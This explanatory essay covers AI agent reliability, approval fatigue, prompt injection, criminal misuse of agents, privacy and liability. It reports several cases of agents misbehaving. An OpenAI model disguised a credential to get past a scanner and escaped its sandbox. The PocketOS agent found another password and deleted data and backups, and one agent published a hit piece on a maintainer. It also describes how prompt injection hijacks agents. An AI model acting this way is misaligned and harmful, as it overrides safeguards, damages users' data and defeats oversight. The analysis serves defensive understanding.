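Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, while one that succeeds in three scores only 0.04. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score therefore drops from 1 to 0, though most users would call that an improvement. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly designed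 their metrics so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically count as better reliability, but as a result, slow progress on consistency doesn't show that agents are becoming less useful. Their results on reworded instructions and confidence do not depend on this formula.

The tests also cover a narrow range of work, with only one scaffold for each set of tasks, and products such as Claude Code might do better or worse. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors grow over long sessions as a question for future research, so their results don't include the per-step error rates needed to calculate how errors compound over long tasks.

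An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so reliability might stop being a separate problem once agents are capable enough. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that for unattended work with high stakes, this would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They acknowledge that extending their trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in only three years, but they reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. That sounds plausible from experience with debugging software, but two years of data is too little to settle it.

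### Actions that nobody can undo

Averages are especially misleading when a few failures cause most of the harm. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would have a very good average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as mostly benign, with a few that are catastrophic, and recommends testing both how often a system fails and whether it can recover.

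Whether an action can be undone depends more on the system around it than on the command itself. Deleting a database does much less harm if there is a recent copy that the agent can't reach. Replit's customers could restore their databases with a rollback feature. The Stack points out that the company's quick-start documentation described this feature, though Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it told him a rollback wasn't possible.

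PocketOS came closer to a permanent loss because the deletion also removed the backups. Early reports described a partial recovery with large gaps, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Some harm had already happened by then. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes Crane as saying that rental companies could not find records for some of the people arriving to pick up their cars.

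An AI agent with access to a television production's server may have wiped a finished season and months of work, leaving the show unable to air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

Publishing something is also hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a rival company. The harm was small because the model had revealed a training technique in a friendly contest. If it had posted customers' medical records, people who had seen them would still have known what was in them after the page was closed.

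### Why people stop checking

The obvious protection is to have a person approve anything drastic, but people who face too many prompts stop paying close attention to them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

The paid testers in Anthropic's study of such prompts blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, according to the software blog Hyrax. An automated check missed about one in nine of the same commands, blocking 89%, and did not get worse in longer sessions.

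Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. Hyrax compares this figure with users' 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. They may also reject plans more often because plans give them more to disagree with. Either way, people seem to use more judgement when they can see what the agent is trying to achieve.

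Many approval prompts don't show users what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

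*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because the information a person needs may lie outside that action. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to a stranger. OpenAI saw something similar when its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to look at the whole sequence of actions. It replayed some of the earlier situations with such a monitor and other new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

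*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another way when a user refuses permission. This helps when the user objects only to the method, such as opening a private file that the task doesn't need. When the user objects to the action itself, the agent may come back with another way to get the same result, and the user has to notice and refuse again.

Setting rules in advance could spare people these prompts, but it may protect them less well than judging each action as it comes up. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the first 94 eligible participants included 16 who wrote their own rules. They blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action, though the size of the difference is uncertain because the group was so small. In the full study, participants who judged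 each action still approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or about 40%.

Approval works best when agents ask rarely and people know what they are risking. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. A person who sees "this will delete the only copy" once a week is more likely to stop and think than one who sees fifty file names in a morning.

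### Are these ordinary software faults?

A tired employee or a badly written script could have done the same damage as the AI agent in the PocketOS disaster. The company had left an unrestricted token where a program could find it, the cloud service didn't ask for confirmation, and a single command could delete both the data and the backups. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards, rather than blaming one bad agent. His complaint that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" is a version of an old rule in computer security that written instructions are no substitute for technical restrictions.

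People who see familiar faults here are largely right about what to fix first, and Replit's response supports their view. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change the code. Separating test systems from live ones is standard practice and would have protected Lemkin's data whatever the agent did.

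Their account is less convincing about how to find such failures beforehand. A conventional script usually does the same thing each time it runs in the same conditions, so a programmer can learn a lot about its future behaviour by testing it. An agent may take different actions each time it is given the same instruction. Rabanser and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by setting "temperature", which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever the models allowed it, but results still varied between runs. Tiny differences in how busy servers do arithmetic can change a model's output, and one different word early on can lead to a different series of actions. OpenAI likewise warns that its replays won't always reproduce the original misbehaviour. An agent that leaves the database alone in twenty tests may therefore still delete it on another run.

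Ordinary software and employees can also be unpredictable, so unpredictability alone doesn't make agents a new kind of problem. But a script that lacks the right password normally stops with an error message, whereas the PocketOS agent found another password. Permission mistakes that were harmless for years can become dangerous when a program starts looking for ways around obstacles.

OpenAI's sandbox had a weakness of this kind. Earlier models found no way out and gave up on posting to GitHub, while the new one kept trying for an hour and succeeded. The weakness was a software fault that OpenAI needed to fix, but tests with the earlier models had not exposed it.

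## Agents hijacked by outsiders or used for crime

People use "AI hacking" for two harms. In one, an outsider takes over someone's agent and turns it against its user. In the other, criminals use their own agent against their victims. Owners can reduce the danger from hijacking by giving their agents fewer permissions. But the victims of a criminal's agent have no control over it, so they depend on their own security and on the AI company noticing the crime and closing the account.

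### Why planted instructions work

An outsider can hijack an agent by prompt injection, using an email, a web page or even a comment in a program's code. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form, such as in the surname box, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the contents of the box to the database separately, so that the database never runs what was typed in the box.

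David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such remedy. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. Nothing in that process separates instructions from material the model should only read. Developers can label the email as data, or train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey them. David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent the attack completely.

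Filters have a similar weakness. Blocking known phrases achieves little because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He considers that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can try again.

Willison also complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its developer's rules. Software companies that make this mistake may ignore prompt injection, because they assume the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer from someone else's chatbot.

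### Three conditions for a data leak

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

The agent that chases a flight refund through its user's email account has all three. The inbox contains passport scans and password-reset messages, anyone who knows the address can put text in it, and the agent can send email. Without breaking into the account, a scammer could email instructions to forward the scans, and the agent might follow them if it comes across the message while looking for the booking. An assistant that drafts a letter from pasted details is much safer because it can't search the inbox or send anything.

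Removing any one of the conditions prevents the leak, but usually makes the agent less useful. If it can write only to the airline, it can't send the scans to a scammer, but it also can't contact the card company when the airline refuses to pay. Closing every way out is also hard, because even loading an image from a website can send data to whoever runs the site. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, and says the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the way out. People who combine tools from several companies can't rely on such fixes, because no single company is responsible for the combination. Willison later described a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a poisoned web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect a programmer's credentials and code and send them out through a browser.

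The three conditions cover only leaks. A hijacked agent with a bank card could pay a false fee without touching private files. It could also harm its user by hiding information. In one test scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has to make an email agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline even though no data leaves the inbox.

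David C recommends a broader rule, that developers should assume an attacker could use every tool the agent has. He also likes a suggestion from an online discussion involving Willison, that a model reading someone's text should have only the permissions that person would have. Under that suggestion, the refund agent could not send email or make payments whenever it opened a stranger's message. This would be safe but inconvenient, since most of the agent's job is reading messages and replying to them.

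### How often the attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included shopping, health care, programming and operating a computer through its screen. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In most of the others, the harmful action alone was enough.

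About 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include attempts that participants abandoned after seeing the agent's response. About 13% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted for judging succeeded. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Unlike a stranger sending an email, the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. But they couldn't adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

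Developers have since reported large improvements. The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, and from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which The Decoder summarises in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat gives results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has published a separate test of browser agents.

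| Test | What the rate measures | Before | After | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 using a browser | Share of an adaptive attacker's attempts that succeed | 8.0% | 1.4% | Added safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface | Chance of a breach within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | Added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude models on a Gray Swan test | Success rate after 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
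| GPT models on a Gray Swan test | Chance of a breach within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| GPT models against OpenAI's automated attacks | Average share of attacks that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% | GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |

Each row shows an improvement, but readers can't rank companies by comparing rows, since even the two Gray Swan tests may have used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's smallest figure also deserves some caution because the company's internal test is based on GPT-Red, the automated attacker it trains its models against. The 8.5% from an outside firm is probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar attacks.

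Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. On an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks got through Claude Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be more than 99%. The lower measured figure suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others.

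An attacker can also send a single message to many people's agents. If one attempt in 500 worked, a message that reached 100,000 agents would hijack about 200 of them. Nobody knows the real rate, which would depend on spam filters and on what those agents could do.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but the true rate could still be about 2% if the scenarios were a random sample. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

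TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* therefore recommends keeping human approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions. That seems sensible, but people who click "approve" by reflex will catch few hijackings, especially when the harmful action looks like part of the task. The competition's organisers deliberately chose such actions.

### How a hijacking differs from phishing or malware

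Phishing deceives a person, and malware usually has to run on the victim's device. Prompt injection can work without either, because it uses access the user has already given the agent. If the agent sends a harmful email, it does so from the user's own account, with the right password, so the email may look normal to security software. The agent's summary may look normal too. A log would usually show what happened, but few users will read hundreds of lines to check a refund claim.

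Attackers may also be able to reuse a method more easily on agents than on people, because people differ in experience and suspicion, while every copy of a model has much the same weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. But a developer that fixes a weakness can also protect all its users at once, which nobody can do for people who fall for phishing.

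Security specialists knew about this problem before language models existed. They call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using special permissions that person doesn't have. The usual remedy, limiting what the program may do, still works for agents. But David C thinks that programmers can only reduce the risk from a language model, whereas they can fix an ordinary confused deputy.

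### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90% claim

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

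The operators chose the targets, and software divided the work among several copies of Claude. These agents mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to the group. The operators decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use the stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on their own.

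That figure describes the amount of work, not who was in charge. Anthropic bases it on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but gives no formula. In one of its examples, the agent spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time is about 3 or 4%, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign, even though the person made the decision to attack.

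Critics doubted that the campaign was as autonomous or as novel as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users do. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that outsiders could have used to check its account, such as the attackers' internet addresses.

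Some of Anthropic's own findings support the critics. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Most of the 30 targets also seem to have avoided a breach. But a few successes could still be worthwhile for spies who spent only minutes on each approval, and Anthropic gives no comparable figures for campaigns without AI.

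### The criminal cases of 2026

Criminals were already using agents before the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest account of criminal use since then. The company released it on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time, the company published technical traces for several of the groups.

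The clearest criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used the access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Affiliates also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay.

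Anthropic has good evidence of what these people did with Claude, because it could examine their use of the service. It knows less about the rest of their operations, and some details, such as control of car chargers in people's homes, are the criminals' own claims. The company also sells Claude for cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in showing that attackers use AI. It says it chose these cases because they were notable rather than typical.

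They therefore can't show how common such crime is. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That number leaves out criminals Anthropic didn't catch and those who used other companies' models.

### What agents add to ordinary crime

Most of the crimes in the 2026 report are familiar. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks, selling stolen data and extorting companies before they had AI. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group used new bait in an otherwise familiar fraud. It sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their login details.

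Agents mainly increase how much work a few people can do. Criminals who break into an unfamiliar company normally have to learn how its systems are connected before they can find anything valuable. An agent can do much of that work for them, and can target several victims at once. In one case, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, which leaves defenders little time to notice.

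Agents can also change attackers' tools during an operation. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Detection used to slow attackers down because they had to write a replacement. If agents can reliably do this for them, detection will slow them less, though Anthropic says only that attackers could "at least in theory" outpace defenders.

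The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is a lone French-speaking activist who took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. But ShinyHunters had carried out large data thefts before, and the Russian case matches public reporting on an established espionage group. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. Showing how much AI helped would require knowing what the same people could have done without it.

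Criminals now steal access to AI. A company's software uses a secret key to send requests to a model, and the company pays for every request made with that key. A criminal who steals a key can sell it, or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Another group, the Russian-speaking GTG-50020, used both hijacking and its own agents. It had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. In 2026 it planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then handed over the vendor's keys to several companies' models. The group switched its own agents to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and other targets. It later used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude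 model, but did not gain access. The attacks made with the stolen keys would have appeared to the model suppliers to come from the vendor.

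## What delegation costs users and bystanders, and who is responsible

An agent can create problems for people even when nobody attacks it and it makes no mistakes. To get a flight refund, for example, it has to read its user's email, including messages from people who never agreed to that. If it does the job well, the user may never learn to do it themselves. It also takes up the time of the airline's staff, who may be dealing with thousands of other agents that day.

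### How much a useful agent has to see

Meredith Whittaker, president of the nonprofit messaging service Signal, repeatedly warned during 2025 about how much access agents need. In March she described an agent that arranges a trip to a concert and tells the user's friends. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her as saying it would need "something that looks like root permission". Root permission lets a program do anything on a device.

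By July she was using a restaurant booking as her example, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). The agent needs the calendar to find a free evening, the browser to find a restaurant, a credit card to book it, and the user's contacts and messages to arrange the evening with friends. Each request is reasonable, but together they give one program a view of the user's life that no single app has.

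Whittaker's argument depends on how phones and computers keep programs apart. Signal, for example, can't open the user's calendar. It also encrypts each message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can decrypt it. But the recipient's phone has to display readable text, and if the phone's maker has built an agent into the operating system, underneath the apps, that agent may be able to read the text too. The encryption would still work, but it would no longer keep the conversation between two people. Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, quotes Whittaker as saying that this access "really nullifies our reason for being".

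Whittaker acknowledged in July that she was using "root" loosely and that not every agent has such access. Her examples show only that an agent sometimes needs some of this information. To book a table, it needs to know which evenings the user is free and to read one group chat, but it doesn't need the name of the user's doctor or ten years of messages. Whether it can see more than it needs depends on how its developer designed it.

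Even narrow access can put the user's friends at risk. Someone who chose Signal because she is hiding from a violent former husband can lose that protection when a friend installs an agent. The friend can agree to share his own messages but can't really agree for her.

### What developers offer in reply

Developers mostly answer that users can control what an agent sees and does. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent that asks permission before a purchase, requires the user to watch while it sends email, and refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Users can type passwords themselves in a mode where OpenAI doesn't collect what they enter, and can disconnect apps a task doesn't need. OpenAI also warned that the agent brought new risks and advised users to weigh the trade-offs.

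Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* objects to leaving those trade-offs to users. It points out that an agent becomes more useful as it gets more data, so companies will be tempted to make sharing easy. It also found that, for some customers, OpenAI had turned on by default a setting that lets it train models on their data. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now says that Plus and Pro subscribers opt in to this use of their data. OpenAI may have changed the default since, or the two organisations may mean different things by opting in.

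Other developers restrict the agent itself. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving each agent its own account so that Windows can apply different rules to the agent and the user. The feature is off by default. In the test version, the agent could access a few common folders, such as Documents and Pictures, and needed permission to access others. Microsoft later added a consent step for the common folders too, but Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) found that users could only allow access to all of them together. A person who wants help sorting holiday photos therefore also has to give the agent access to the Documents folder, which may contain tax returns.

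These measures address much of Whittaker's complaint on behalf of users, but they give app developers no say. Signal wants operating systems to let an app refuse agents access to its data. In November 2026, without waiting for that option, it released an update for iPhones and Android phones that tries to keep agents out of private chats. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that the protection is on by default. Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, which relays reporting by Politico, says the update blocks screenshots so that an agent can't read the screen. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's claims.

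In the same report, Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's head of strategy, also warns that agents could make it easier for governments to read people's messages. A government now has to break the encryption or plant software on people's phones. If an agent collects the messages, the government could simply ask the company that runs the agent for them. Tiwari gives no example of a government doing this.

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, argues that agents can also protect privacy. In Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?*, he says a person could use a six-word prompt to opt out of all the data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information. This is a real benefit, because few people would spend a weekend filling in those forms. But the agent needs only a name, an address and a browser for that job, so the example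 supports using agents but does little to justify giving them access to a whole inbox.

### Trust, skill and jobs

People may also trust an agent too much. Anthropic's study of approval prompts measured how often people miss a dangerous command, but much less is known about whether they notice when an agent serves somebody else's interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) lists this as an unsettled question, along with whether an agent might benefit its developer by collecting information about a competitor's products. An AI travel agent could follow every instruction and still cost its user money by favoring hotels that pay its developer a commission, without telling the user. Human salespeople are known to do this kind of thing, but for now it is conjecture that agents do.

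Researchers have begun to measure loss of skill, mostly among people who use AI tools as assistants. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors later worked without it, they found growths that can turn into cancer in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

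Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did use random assignment. They had 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This measures what people failed to learn in one short session, not the loss of skills they already had. An agent leaves its user even less of the work to do, so the effect could be larger, but neither study tested that.

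The claim that delegation weakens judgement in general goes well beyond this evidence. Most Americans in the ABC poll saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI. Whittaker occasionally uses AI to format a document but won't ask it questions, because she doesn't want its answer to cut short her own thinking, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. Her habit is sensible for a writer, but it isn't evidence that delegation weakens judgement. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead took nearly the opposite view in 1911, when he wrote that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them.

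Losing a skill matters most when people still need it to check the agent's work. Forgetting how to fill in an airline's web form does little harm, but a passenger who has never learned the difference between a refund and a voucher can't tell that the agent has accepted a bad offer.

Employers delegate too, including work that employees used to do. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, of Stanford, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Sceptics suspect other causes, because many of the exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The Stanford team's earlier work compared workers within the same companies, which removes some of that effect but perhaps not all of it. The 19% figure also covers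 exposure to all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents, and used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. The agent's account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

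Shambaugh gives the fullest account in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He says he closed the request for two reasons. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than fixing the code himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

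The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog about its work. The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. The operator supervised the agent day to day with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality contained the phrase "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

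Outsiders can't confirm most of that statement. Shambaugh collected the account's public activity and found that it had run day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody told it to attack him, since the operator could have sent a message at any time. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) uses the word "allegedly" in a heading, which seems right. Shambaugh also says that agents could blackmail people, but he describes no threat in his own case, only the published attack.

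By Shambaugh's own impression, not a survey, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had read its post and not his. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Readers knew whom to blame for that mistake. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and Shambaugh reports that the reporter responsible apologised. The agent also wrote an apology, but it left its attack online, and its operator has remained anonymous.

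Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether the agent acted alone, because either way harassment has become easy and hard to trace. He is right as far as the person under attack is concerned, but it makes a large difference to what the operator did wrong. Someone who orders an attack intends harm, while someone who tells an agent to answer its own critics and doesn't read the answers is careless. The operator also kept the agent running for six days after the attack, which is hard to explain by ignorance.

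### When many agents meet

One agent writing to one volunteer is a nuisance, but many agents together create problems that no single agent would. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides these problems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents have compatible goals but take conflicting actions. Suppose a storm cancels a married couple's flight, and each spouse has an agent. Each agent rebooks both spouses, but the agents choose different flights. Each then cancels the other's booking because it looks like a duplicate, which leaves the couple with no seats.

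In a conflict, the agents' goals clash and they all do worse than they could have done with an agreement. After the same storm, every passenger's agent might hold two seats while it compares prices, which is sensible for its user because holding a spare is free. A plane with 100 free seats would then be full after 50 passengers, and the other 50 would wait although there is room for them. An airline can prevent this by charging for holds, but only once it has noticed the problem.

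Collusion is cooperation that harms others. The best evidence of it comes from pricing software much simpler than today's agents. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, which began adopting such software around 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, but the pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned, without being told to, not to undercut each other.

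Agents can also overload a service until it stops working well for anyone. Matplotlib's volunteers were dealing with a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code before the attack on Shambaugh, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Some of it came from people pasting in a chatbot's output and some from agents acting by themselves. Few people used to submit much code because writing it took so long. Agents save the sender that time, but a person still has to read the code.

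A modest increase in traffic can cause much longer delays. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from a claim's arrival to its completion is 1/(*m* − *a*) hours, where *m* is the number of claims that staff can handle per hour and *a* is the number that arrive per hour. If a refund desk can handle 100 claims an hour and receives 80, a claim takes three minutes on average. If passengers' agents raise the number received to 95, an increase of less than a fifth, the average time quadruples to 12 minutes. If more than 100 claims keep arriving each hour, the queue grows without limit.

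The airline might respond with fees, identity checks or a rule that customers must telephone. These measures would slow the agents down, but they would also burden passengers who have never used one. Matplotlib's rule about human involvement is a mild version of the same response, and it also excludes some good contributions.

Apart from the petrol study and the maintainers' experience, most of this is still reasoning about what agents might do. Mohanty expects agents to be running financial transactions across the economy by the end of 2027, and describes how one failure could spread from a customer to a business to a whole sector. The forecast is based partly on interviews with people at AI companies, who may know more than outsiders but also sell agents.

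### One wrongful refund

To see who might be responsible when an agent does wrong, suppose a passenger's refund agent finds his travelling companion's password in an old email and uses it to file a claim. The agent accepts a $600 voucher in her name, and the airline treats her right to cash as settled. The passenger is asleep at the time. He bought the agent from a small company, and it runs on a large developer's model.

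The passenger asked for his own money back and never mentioned his companion. He could have foreseen that an unattended agent might make a mistake, but probably not this one. He could have prevented it by limiting the agent's access to his email or by approving each action. He can probably afford $600, and his companion knows where he lives, which makes him the easiest of the three to pursue. If the agent had wiped a business's records instead, he could not have paid for the damage.

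The deployer, the company that sold the agent, could foresee this more easily. It chose the model, tools and permissions, and it learns from all its customers' complaints. It could have blocked logins to any account but the customer's, or made the agent ask before settling a claim. It can also cover the cost of rare mistakes through its prices or buy insurance. But a small start-up may have closed by the time anyone sues.

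The model's developer knew in general that agents sometimes use passwords nobody gave them, and no large developer could plausibly deny this after the PocketOS deletion and OpenAI's own report on its sandbox. The developer could have trained the model not to do this, and it has the money to pay. But it never saw the inbox and didn't choose the permissions. If it had to pay for every such case, it would become the insurer of products it had no part in designing.

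The airline could have asked for a code from the companion's phone before accepting the login. The companion could also have kept her password out of an email, and a court might reduce her compensation because she didn't.

The same person can be both user and deployer, as was the case with the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh. The operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for each developer to foresee or prevent the harm.

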